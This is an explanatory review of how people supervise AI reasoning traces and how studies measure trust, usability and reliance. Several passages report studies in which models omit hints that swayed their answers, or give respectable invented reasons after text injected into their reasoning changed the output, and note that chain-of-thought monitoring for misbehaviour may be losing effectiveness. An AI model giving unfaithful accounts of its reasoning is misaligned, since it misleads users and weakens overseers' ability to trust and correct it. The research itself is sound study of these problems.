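# Trust and perceived usability in interfaces for supervising AI reasoning: how they are measured and what user studies find

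## What does it mean to supervise an AI's reasoning?

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often write out steps before they give an answer, and many products show users those steps, in full or shortened. Supervising an AI's reasoning means reading the steps shown and deciding, partly based on them, what to do with the answer. Researchers study whether people who see the reasoning accept right answers and reject wrong ones more often than people who see only the answer, and whether their trust in the system rises and falls with its accuracy.

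In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) give an example in which someone asks a model how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model's text puts the launch in 1992 and subtracts 1992 from 2025 to get 33. The subtraction is correct and follows from the previous line, but Hubble was launched in 1990, so the answer should be 35. The user can accept 33, reject it, or correct the date and let the model continue, but a user who checks only that each line follows from the previous one will accept the wrong answer.

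### What the interface displays

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer. Traces can be long; the 13 that Chen and colleagues used to test an error detector had 28 to 154 statements each. Most commercial products therefore show a reasoning summary, a shortened version that the provider controls. According to the same researchers, in March 2026 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed summaries in their user interfaces, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw text.

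A post-hoc explanation can look much like a reasoning trace, but a model writes it after the answer, to justify it, and that model may not be the one that gave the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed some participants DeepSeek R1's reasoning trace and others an argument for R1's answer that a different model had written independently. Participants then rated whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the independent argument helpful in 83.0% of cases and the trace in 56.5%, even though the argument was less connected to how R1 reached its answer.

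Interfaces for supervising agents, which are AI systems that browse the web, run code or operate other software, add two more displays. A plan lists the steps the agent is due to take, though the agent may depart from it. An action trace records what the agent did, such as opening pages, pressing buttons and running code. The trace does not depend on the model's own description of events when ordinary software records it, but it does not show why the agent took each step.

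### The supervisor's job

The simplest task is to judge whether the AI's answer is correct. Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates this task with eight hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The AI's answers to half of the problems were wrong. The researchers picked problems that participants could follow but mostly could not solve, so that participants would have to rely on the display.

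Locating an error takes more work because the supervisor has to find the step where the reasoning went wrong, and one false premise can invalidate dozens of later lines that are otherwise sound. When Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users about this task, several complained that traces were too long and repetitive, and that they could not connect conclusions to premises when the text doubled back. The users also read traces in different ways. One first checked whether the plan was reasonable, another went to the key assumptions, and a third treated repetition as a sign that the model was having difficulty.

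A user steers the reasoning by editing a step, deleting it or adding a constraint, and the model continues from there. Unlike the other two jobs, steering depends on the assumption that changing the displayed text changes the answer.

Success at one job does not guarantee success at another. For example, a person may reject 33 because they happen to remember the right figure, without finding the line with the wrong date.

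### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots, process control and similar systems, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person does with the system, which here means accepting, changing or rejecting its output. Trustworthiness is how capable the system actually is.

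Lee and See connect trust with reliance using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes influence intentions, and intentions influence behaviour. Trust is the attitude. For example, a person who believes an AI got two dates wrong last week may not trust it much, and so may intend to check its dates. Whether they do depends on their workload, the time available, the effort involved and their confidence in their own ability. Lee and See give the example of an operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it but has no time to engage it.

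People can also rely on a system they say they distrust. Suppose an insurance clerk reviews 120 AI-drafted decisions a day, each with a reasoning summary. On a questionnaire, she rates her trust in the system at 2 out of 7. Checking a draft properly against the file takes fifteen minutes, but her schedule allows four, and she must justify every rejection in writing. She accepts all 120. Researchers would judge her wary from the questionnaire alone but trusting from the click log alone. Accepting the drafts may even be sensible if she thinks the AI is right six times in ten and that she would be right only five times in ten with four minutes per case.

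Records of real conversations have the same limitation. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. In 28.7% of them, the user visibly checked the claim, for instance by asking for a source, or challenged it. Biswas and Lin count the rest, in which the user went on without doing either, as acceptance, but they note that the labels describe visible acts, not private trust. Someone who moved on may have believed the answer, looked it up elsewhere or stopped caring. The percentage is also approximate, because a language model assigned the labels and a single human coder checked a sample of them.

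People can trust a system too much or too little for what it can do. Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and the system's capability "calibration", and a mismatch can lead to what they call "misuse" or "disuse". In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

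Studies of AI advice mostly use the terms overreliance, which means accepting wrong output, and underreliance, which means rejecting correct output. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting wrong output, case by case.

A supervisor needs to judge an AI's answers case by case, because a person can be well calibrated on average and still be no help. If an AI gets seven answers in ten right and the user gives every answer 70% confidence, the user's average confidence matches the AI's accuracy, but the user has no idea which three to reject. That user lacks discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

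Perceived usability is how easy and satisfactory people say an interface is. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, and it can differ from how well people perform with the interface. For example, a summary of the Hubble trace might read "subtracted the launch year from 2025". This summary is shorter and more pleasant to read than the full text, but it omits the one detail that would have exposed the mistake.

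### Whether the trace shows what produced the answer

According to Lee and See, people base trust in a machine on information about its performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose. Displayed reasoning provides information about process only if it is faithful, although it looks like such information either way. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a faithful trace as one that reflects the intermediate information on which the model relied.

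*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithful reasoning in measurable terms. Reasoning is faithful when the prompt P influences the answer A through the reasoning C. One condition, sufficiency, is that P carries almost no further information about A once C is known, so the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero. Sufficiency is not enough alone, because a model could work out its answer directly from the prompt and also write reasoning that happens to match. A second condition is therefore that the answer needed the reasoning.

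A common test is to plant a hint in the question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Mehta (2026) ran this test on 11 models in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, using multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong option. One hint was a remark that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B. When told simply to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes in 99.4% of trials.

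The 20.7% counts every trial, including those where the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, and failing to mention a hint that had no effect is not obviously unfaithful. The trials where the model picked the hinted option are more informative. Mehta's tallies contain 1,281 of these across all three versions of the instructions, and the reasoning left out the hint in 382 of them, about 30%. None of these omissions occurred under the version that required models to report hints, so the share under the other two must be higher than 30%. The 99.4% is weaker evidence because the follow-up question was leading. When Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that had none, they still reported hints 68.2% of the time.

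How often models acknowledge a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. In one comparison in *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models acknowledged leaked answers in 1–3% of cases and hints about the user's opinion in 17–47%.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted text into models' reasoning traces, a method they call thought injection. They asked three open models for lists with an expected item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Without the insertion, the expected item appeared in more than 99% of lists. They then inserted a line in the trace with an instruction to leave Einstein out and either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name). Afterward, they asked the model why Einstein was missing.

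| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Reason disclosed | Item still listed, plausible reason | Reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Instead of the inserted reason, the models typically gave a respectable one, such as wanting to cover a diversity of fields. The disclosure rates make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because Hao and colleagues asked the follow-up question after every run, including runs where the item was still on the list and there was nothing to disclose. That cannot explain the result for Qwen3-8B, which dropped the item in 92% of lists under the extreme reason and disclosed why in 1%. Text in the trace does affect the answer, which is encouraging for supervisors who hope to steer a model by editing its reasoning,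 but asking the model afterwards why it gave an answer looks like a poor way to find out.

Even where a trace matters as a whole, its wording is a weak guide to which parts matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model many times from each point in its reasoning and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, the model wrote two sentences that looked nearly interchangeable, each about a possible error and the need for a second look. The first did not change the probability of the final answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found, across nine open-weight models, that the reasoning often continues after the model has settled on its answer.

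Readers' intuition does not make up for this. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people a step from a trace and asked which of four earlier steps would, if deleted, cause the model to write something different. They chose correctly 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. In one item, the later step read "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence restating that distance was the tempting choice, but the correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The question itself also gave the distance, so deleting the restatement might change nothing even if the model had used it. The test therefore measures which steps the model could not do without, and the model may have used others. Someone who wants to change the result by cutting a line from a trace still needs to know which steps the model could not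 do without.

Traces still carry information. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. It is uncertain how long this will last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

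### A correct answer, sound steps and a faithful account

The faithfulness of a reasoning trace, its soundness, and the correctness of its answer are easy to confuse. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured the last two separately, using artificial arithmetic word problems in which a program can check every step. They trained small models, of 124 million parameters, only on valid traces. On problems like those in training, correct answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, the models answered 58% correctly, but 31.6% of those correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of the invalid traces had correct form and correct arithmetic and failed only because some step used the wrong quantities, the sort of fault that a person skimming the text would miss.

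In a second experiment, the researchers scrambled a tenth of the words in the training traces. The resulting models did about as well on the hardest problems (60%), but none of the traces they produced were valid. Commercial models are much larger and trained differently, so these percentages do not apply to them. The experiment does show that a correct answer does not guarantee that the steps before it are valid. Puduppully and colleagues also point out that they did not measure faithfulness, and that a model may compute something useful internally while the text it produces is invalid.

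The Hubble question shows how correct answers, sound steps and faithful accounts can occur in different combinations. A trace might misdate the launch to 1992, then subtract incorrectly and arrive at 35, which is the correct answer reached by unsound steps. Another might give the right date and the right subtraction although the model had copied 35 from a note in the prompt. Its answer is correct and its steps are sound, but it is not a faithful account of how the model got the answer. The original trace, with its wrong date and its answer of 33, could well be a faithful record of a mistake. It is the most useful of the three for a supervisor who wants to repair the reasoning, since correcting the date should correct the answer. But it is also the most dangerous if the supervisor only has to accept or reject the trace and does not know when Hubble was launched, because every step after the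 first line follows correctly.

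## How do questionnaires measure trust and perceived usability?

Trust is an attitude, so researchers mostly measure it by asking people about it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements about the system, and researchers average the ratings. Researchers measure perceived usability in much the same way. Some questionnaires have been tested far more than others, although their scores look alike. Some trust questionnaires also contain statements about speed and liking that would fit just as well in a usability questionnaire.

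### The Jian scale

The most widely used trust questionnaire began as a report for the US Air Force. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) wanted a general measure of trust in automation that did not depend on any one theory of trust. Seven students of linguistics and English first sorted a long list of words by whether they had to do with trust. Another 120 people rated how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or distrust, and 30 people then rated the similarity of every pair in a set of 30 words. The researchers grouped the words by similarity and used the groups to write the questionnaire's twelve statements. A journal version was published in 2000.

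Five of the statements express distrust: the system is deceptive, it behaves in an underhanded way, I am suspicious of it, I am wary of it, and its actions will do harm. The other seven express trust: I am confident in the system, it provides security, it has integrity, it is dependable, it is reliable, I can trust it, and I am familiar with it. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

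None of the participants in this work rated an actual machine. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database at George Mason University, a collection of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research, say it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements before publication.

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because two sets of word ratings for trust in machines had a correlation of −0.95. When one group of people rated a word as close to trust, another group tended to rate it as far from distrust. Because this correlation is about the meaning of words, it doesn't show whether a person's trust in a particular system falls whenever their distrust rises. For example, someone can find a chatbot reliable at arithmetic and deceptive about its sources, even if they know that "reliable" and "deceptive" are near opposites.

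Researchers who treat trust and distrust as a single dimension reverse the five distrust answers, by subtracting each from 8, and average all twelve. Others keep two separate averages. The choice matters most for people whose trust and distrust are both low or both high. Suppose a newcomer with no opinion of a system answers 2 to every statement. Their single score is (5 × 6 + 7 × 2) / 12 = 3.67. An experienced user who relies on the system for some tasks and checks everything it does on others answers 6 to every statement, and scores (5 × 2 + 7 × 6) / 12 = 4.33. Both scores are near the middle of the scale, even though the newcomer reported little trust or distrust and the experienced user reported a lot of both.

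Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original questionnaire skews answers towards positive ratings, so the middle of the scale is not a neutral point. A mean of 4.8 out of 7 therefore does not show that people trust the system. Comparisons between groups that answered the same questionnaire are safer, provided that the skew affects both groups equally.

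### How well the Jian scale works for AI

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the Jian scale in two studies, each with 270 Americans. Participants read a short description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that recommends phone plans, and of how well or badly it had served them in the past. In the first study, good performance raised trust scores by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations, depending on the system. The second study varied the system's integrity. In one version, the assistant listed sponsored phone plans first without saying so. Scores again differed greatly between versions.

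The twelve items also showed high reliability, which here means that answers to different items moved together. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For k items whose answers have an average correlation of r with one another, its standardised form is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With twelve items and an average correlation of 0.55, alpha is 6.6 / 7.05, or 0.94, the value McGrath and colleagues found in both studies. Alpha rises with the number of items even when they fall into separate groups, so a high value does not prove that the items measure a single attitude. In the same data, the items formed two groups, one for trust and one for distrust. The design of such studies also raises alpha. When half of the participants read about a good system and half about a bad one, nearly all answers shift together, which increases the correlations between items.

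Participants' ratings of the statement "I can trust the AI assistant" correlated at 0.81 to 0.92 with their average ratings of three statements about intention, one of which was that they would follow the system's recommendation. Correlations this high suggest that the two questionnaires measure nearly the same thing. Participants had no real recommendation to accept or reject, so the results don't show whether trust predicts what people actually do.

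Scharowski and colleagues ran a larger test in which 1,485 people each watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. In each pair, one system worked and the other failed. The failing chatbot said, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. With two weak items removed from the questionnaire, mean trust was 4.53 for the accurate chatbot and 1.78 for the inaccurate one. Mean distrust was 2.13 for the accurate chatbot and 4.60 for the inaccurate one.

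The validation studies show that the questionnaire detects changes in trust when failures are obvious, but not that trust follows accuracy when errors are subtle. This limits its use for supervising AI reasoning, where the errors that matter are the ones that look right, such as a launch date that is off by two years. An error that readers do not notice cannot lower their trust, so the questionnaire will accurately record no change.

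### Whether distrust is a separate attitude

Scharowski and colleagues used factor analysis to test whether a single attitude could explain the correlations among the twelve answers. A single factor fitted poorly, with one standard fit index at 0.887 (it should be at least 0.95) and another at 0.157 (it should be below 0.06). Two factors, trust and distrust, fitted better. Each set of items was reliable (alpha 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust), and the two scores correlated at −0.70, which is strong but well short of −1. The researchers advise against a combined score and recommend averaging the seven trust items and the five distrust items separately, without reversing the distrust items. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors but still averaged all twelve items, so two studies that both report "trust on the Jian scale" may have calculated different scores.

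The second factor may simply reflect how the questionnaire is written. All the distrust items are negative statements, and they come first. People who read carelessly, or who tend to agree with whatever they read, answer negative statements differently from positive ones, and this alone can make the negative items group together. Scharowski and colleagues have some evidence that this isn't the full explanation, because they also asked participants about their emotions while watching the videos. Positive emotion correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative emotion correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, each emotion should have correlated about equally strongly with both.

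That argument is only suggestive, because the emotion questionnaire also consists of pleasant and unpleasant words, and a habit of answering the two kinds differently could produce the same pattern. In addition, each video showed a system that either worked or failed, so none gave viewers a reason to feel strong trust and strong distrust at the same time. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot settle whether trust has one dimension or two.

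For displays of reasoning, it seems prudent to report trust and distrust scores separately. A trace with a competent calculation and an obvious guess a few lines apart could plausibly raise both. The combined score would then hardly change, and researchers might conclude that the display had no effect. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure and report distrust.

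### Körber's questionnaire and the propensity to trust

Moritz Körber developed his Trust in Automation questionnaire, published in 2018, for research on automated driving. Respondents rate 19 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Only two statements concern trust itself, that the respondent trusts the system and can rely on it. The others cover things that might explain trust: whether the system is competent, whether its behaviour is understandable and predictable, whether its developers mean well, and whether the respondent knows similar systems or tends to trust automation in general. Researchers reverse the scores for negative statements and average each group of statements separately, so they can use only the groups they need.

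People's general tendency to trust, called propensity to trust, is worth measuring before they see the system. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logical reasoning questions with AI advice. Some completed a tutorial showing that the advice could be wrong. The tutorial did not change how much people said they trusted the AI, but their general propensity to trust had a considerable influence on it. In a small experiment, one group may by chance be more trusting than the other, which can look like an effect of the interface.

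McGrath and colleagues found that this influence depends on what people have learned about the system's performance. In their first study, propensity to trust machines correlated with trust at 0.41 to 0.67 among participants who read about a system that performed well, but at −0.09 to 0.15 among those who read about one that performed poorly. People may rely on their general attitude until a visible failure gives them more specific evidence. In studies where participants rarely notice the AI's errors, differences in trust scores may therefore partly reflect differences in personality.

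### The trust scale for explainable AI

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, proposed a questionnaire for systems that explain their outputs. Its eight statements have five answers, from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"):

1. I am confident in the tool and feel that it works well.
2. Its outputs are very predictable.
3. It is very reliable, and I can count on it to be correct all the time.
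4. I feel safe that I will get the right answers when I rely on it.
5. It is efficient, in that it works very quickly.
6. I am wary of it.
7. It can do the task better than a novice.
8. I like using it for making decisions.

Researchers reverse-score the sixth answer and average all eight. Hoffman and colleagues took most of the items from earlier scales and inferred reliability and validity from this overlap without testing the new combination. Scharowski and colleagues later tested the scale in an earlier version of their analysis and found that a single factor fitted it well. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with the trust items of the Jian scale, so the two instruments measured practically the same thing, at least for the videos in their study.

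Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale is awkward to use in supervision studies for two reasons. First, they meant it for people with considerable experience of a system, but an online participant may answer it after a handful of problems or, as in the validation study, after one short video. Second, the third statement can lower the trust scores of people who judge the system accurately. Someone who knows that an AI is right nine times in ten should disagree that it is correct all the time, and that answer lowers their score.

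The same work contains an Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which is easy to mistake for a trust measure. Its eight statements are about the explanation, for example that it is satisfying, complete and detailed enough. The last one is that the explanation lets the respondent judge when to trust the system and when not to. People who agree with this statement feel able to judge, but they may be wrong, just as Palod and colleagues' participants were wrong about which text told them how the AI had reached its answer.

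### Short forms and single questions

Answering the twelve-item Jian scale after every AI response would tire participants, so McGrath and colleagues extracted three items for tracking trust over time. Participants rate whether they are confident in the AI assistant, whether it is reliable, and whether they can trust it. In a third study, trust ratings of a good and a bad phone-plan assistant that people read about differed by 2.56 points on the short form (5.22 against 2.66) and by 1.60 points on the full scale (5.05 against 3.45). The short form seems more sensitive because it leaves out items whose ratings change little with the assistant's quality, such as familiarity with the system. It also leaves out distrust and integrity, so it would be a poor choice for studying whether people suspect an AI of misleading them.

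Many studies ask only one question, such as "How much do you trust this AI?", with answers from 1 to 7 or from 0 to 100. Scharowski and colleagues object that one question cannot cover a complex attitude, that researchers seldom test such questions, and that studies word them differently. With one item, researchers also cannot calculate alpha or average out a slip or misreading.

Single questions are easier to justify for repeated ratings of plain trust. The short form has an alpha of 0.97, which by the formula above implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between its three items, so a person's answer to one item largely predicts their answers to the other two. Asking a single well-chosen question after each AI answer may therefore lose little information, and it shows whether trust fell after a wrong answer, which a longer questionnaire at the end of the session cannot do.

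All of these instruments have two limits that better wording cannot remove. A rating of 5 out of 7 does not mean the person expects the AI to be right five times in seven, so no trust score is "correct" for a system with 70% accuracy. A rating of the whole system also cannot show which answers the person would reject. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, give this as a reason to record people's decisions about right and wrong advice as well as their trust.

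### What changes when researchers adapt a scale

To use the Jian scale for AI, researchers usually replace "the system" with "the AI" or something more specific. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications make such changes, and report that researchers rarely check the scale again afterwards. The new wording may affect ratings, because other research has found that people judge the same technology differently depending on whether it is called an "algorithm", a "computer program" or "AI".

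A larger problem arises when the new wording changes what people are rating. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used a German version of the Jian scale that replaced the system with "the explanation" and dropped the item on providing security. Alpha was 0.73 for trust and 0.68 for distrust, compared with 0.94 and 0.88 in Scharowski and colleagues' validation study. The translation, the missing item and the different participants may all have contributed to the lower values, and the validation study's contrast between good and bad systems inflated its figures. The new wording is also ambiguous, because a respondent who calls an explanation dependable might mean that it is true, that it is clear, or that the system behind it works.

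The difficulty is greater when the display shows a model's reasoning. "I can trust the AI" could refer to the final answer, to the individual steps, or to the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. If one study asks about "the AI", a second about "the reasoning" and a third about "the assistant", a higher score in the third is weak evidence that users trusted its display more. Researchers who adapt a scale also can no longer cite the original validation as support for their version, because it covered different sentences.

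### The System Usability Scale

The most common measure of perceived usability is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke developed in the 1980s and published in 1996 as a "quick and dirty" questionnaire. Respondents rate ten statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Odd-numbered statements are favourable to the system and are scored as the answer minus 1. Even-numbered statements are unfavourable and are scored as 5 minus the answer. Each statement therefore contributes 0 to 4 points, and the sum is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score from 0 to 100, with 100 the most favourable.

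Here are invented answers from someone who has just tried an interface for reading AI reasoning.

| Statement, in paraphrase | Answer | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it often | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 4. I would need technical help to use it | 1 | 5 − 1 | 4 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
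| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 5 − 1 | 4 |
| 8. It is cumbersome | 3 | 5 − 3 | 2 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 2 | 5 − 2 | 3 |

The points add up to 31, and 31 × 2.5 = 77.5. One step on any item changes the score by 2.5 points.

A score of 77.5 makes sense only in comparison with other systems' scores, and it is not a percentage. Jeff Sauro, a usability researcher, collected results from about 500 studies and found a mean of 68, so this interface is clearly above average. Bangor, Kortum and Miller (2009), in *Determining What Individual SUS Scores Mean*, also asked respondents to describe the system with an adjective. The mean score was 35.7 for systems that people called "poor", 50.9 for "OK", 71.4 for "good" and 85.5 for "excellent". The invented score falls between the means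 for "good" and "excellent". Most products score above the fifties, even though "OK" is the adjective closest to that range.

These norms come mostly from ordinary software and websites, where users can usually tell whether they have done what they set out to do. None of the ten statements is about whether the system's output is correct, so a person who finds every step of a false argument easy to read can honestly give the interface a score of 90.

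### Workload, user experience and usefulness

NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s, measures how demanding people find a task. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. Higher ratings mean more load, so the performance scale runs from success to failure. In the original procedure, people also compare the six scales in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it is chosen across the 15 pairs.

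Suppose someone checking a trace gives these ratings, with weights in brackets: mental demand 70 (5), effort 60 (4), time pressure 50 (3), frustration 30 (2), performance 20 (1) and physical demand 5 (0). The weighted score is (350 + 240 + 150 + 60 + 20 + 0) / 15, or about 55. Many researchers skip the weighting and take the plain average, which is about 39 for the same ratings, so a reader needs to know which version a study used.

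A low workload score can be a sign of poor supervision. Someone who accepts every answer without reading it will report little effort or frustration, and may rate their performance as excellent because they do not know what they missed. An interface that gets people to check answers properly may well raise their workload score.

In the short User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ-S), which Schrepp, Hinderks and Thomaschewski published in 2017, users rate a product on eight pairs of opposite words, each with a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. Four pairs, such as complicated/easy and confusing/clear, measure how practical the product seems. The other four, such as boring/exciting, measure how appealing it is. The two separate averages are more informative than the overall average, because an interface can score high overall by being novel and attractive even if users find it confusing.

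Studies of new software often use two further scales, perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use, which Fred Davis introduced in 1989 to predict whether people would adopt a computer system. Usefulness items include statements that the system helps the respondent work faster and better. Ease-of-use items include statements that the system is easy to learn and that it is easy to get it to do what one wants. Respondents typically rate each statement on a seven-point scale, and researchers average the ratings for each set. The usefulness score reflects respondents' own estimates of their performance, which are not checked against measured performance.

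### Usability ratings, performance and trust

People's opinions of an interface are only weakly related to how well they perform with it. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, recalculated correlations from the raw data of 73 studies. Satisfaction measures, such as ratings and preferences, correlated at 0.16 with effectiveness (errors and completed tasks) and at 0.20 with efficiency (mainly time). A correlation of 0.16 means that differences in satisfaction account for less than 3% of the differences in effectiveness. There is no reason to expect a closer connection when people supervise AI reasoning, since they often do not learn whether they judged an answer correctly.

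Usability is more directly connected with trust. In *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping* (2003), Gefen, Karahanna and Straub surveyed experienced online shoppers and found that those who considered a shop's website easy to use tended to trust the seller more. A survey like this cannot show which came first, and people who rate one set of statements highly may simply rate the next set highly too. But there are good reasons to think a pleasant interface can raise trust ratings by itself.

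Some trust questionnaires partly measure pleasantness. In Hoffman and colleagues' scale, item 5 is about speed and item 8 is about liking. Suppose a redesign makes an AI respond faster and look better, and a user raises both answers from 2 to 4 while their view of its accuracy stays the same. Their trust score, the average of eight items, rises by half a point. That is more than a quarter of the 1.82-point difference on this scale that Scharowski and colleagues found between an accurate chatbot and one that called the sky brown. Hoffman and colleagues' review of older trust scales found similar items, including how easy the system is to use and how easy it is to follow what it does.

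Mood may also affect trust ratings. The correlation of 0.41 between positive emotion and trust is consistent with people rating a system more highly when they enjoy using it, although trust could equally have improved their mood. There is better evidence that ease of reading affects belief. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones at chance level. If something as irrelevant as colour contrast can make a statement seem truer, a tidy summary could also make faulty reasoning seem sounder.

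Better usability does not always bring higher trust. Schröppel (2026) had 80 people check an AI's solutions to four math word problems, two of which the AI had got wrong, in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. One group saw ordinary step-by-step text. The other saw self-contained, linked steps and could click on one to see what it depended on.

| Measure | Linked steps | Ordinary text |
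|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |

Schröppel used one-sided tests and reports the gains in ease of use and usefulness as statistically significant. Two-sided tests on the same figures give p-values of roughly 0.04 for ease of use and 0.09 for usefulness, so the usefulness result is weak. The differences in trust and in correct judgements were not significant. Participants liked the new display somewhat better, but there is no sign that it helped them. With 80 people, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

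The level of trust is perhaps more informative than the difference between the groups. Both groups rated their trust above 6 out of 7, even after a session in which half of the AI's first solutions were wrong, which left little room for a better interface to raise it. The same model was right about 95% of the time on the full set of problems from which Schröppel drew the four, so the ratings would fit its usual performance but not its performance in this session.

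## How do studies measure reliance and calibration?

Questionnaires only partly predict what people do with an AI's answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated willingness to rely on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, and so accounted for about 18% of the variation. Researchers therefore also record people's decisions, which they score in many ways. The same behaviour can raise some of these scores and lower others.

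Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person reads the displayed reasoning and accepts or rejects each answer. The person uses interface A first, then interface B on a similar set of questions.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 18 |
| All answers accepted | 90 | 96 |
| Correct judgments | 82 | 80 |

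A correct judgment is either accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, so the totals in the last row are 76 + 6 and 78 + 2.

### Agreement, acceptance and false trust

The agreement rate is the simplest measure:

agreement rate = decisions that match the AI's answer / all decisions.

With B, the acceptance rate rises from 90% to 96%, but only two of the six additional answers accepted are right. Correct judgments fall to 80, the number the person would have got by accepting every answer without reading it. A developer could still present the higher acceptance rate as evidence that B inspires more trust.

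Counting correct judgments is better, but the total combines two kinds of mistake, following wrong advice and rejecting right advice, and it depends on how often the AI is right. If an AI is usually right, people can improve their total just by following it more. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

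It is more informative to report two rates:

R = right answers accepted / all right answers

W = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers.

The overreliance rate is W, the share of wrong AI answers that users accept. The underreliance rate is 1 − R, where R is the share of right answers they accept. From A to B, R rises only from 95% to 97.5%, while W rises from 70% to 90%.

Palod and colleagues use a measure that starts from the accepted answers. They define false trust as

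false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted.

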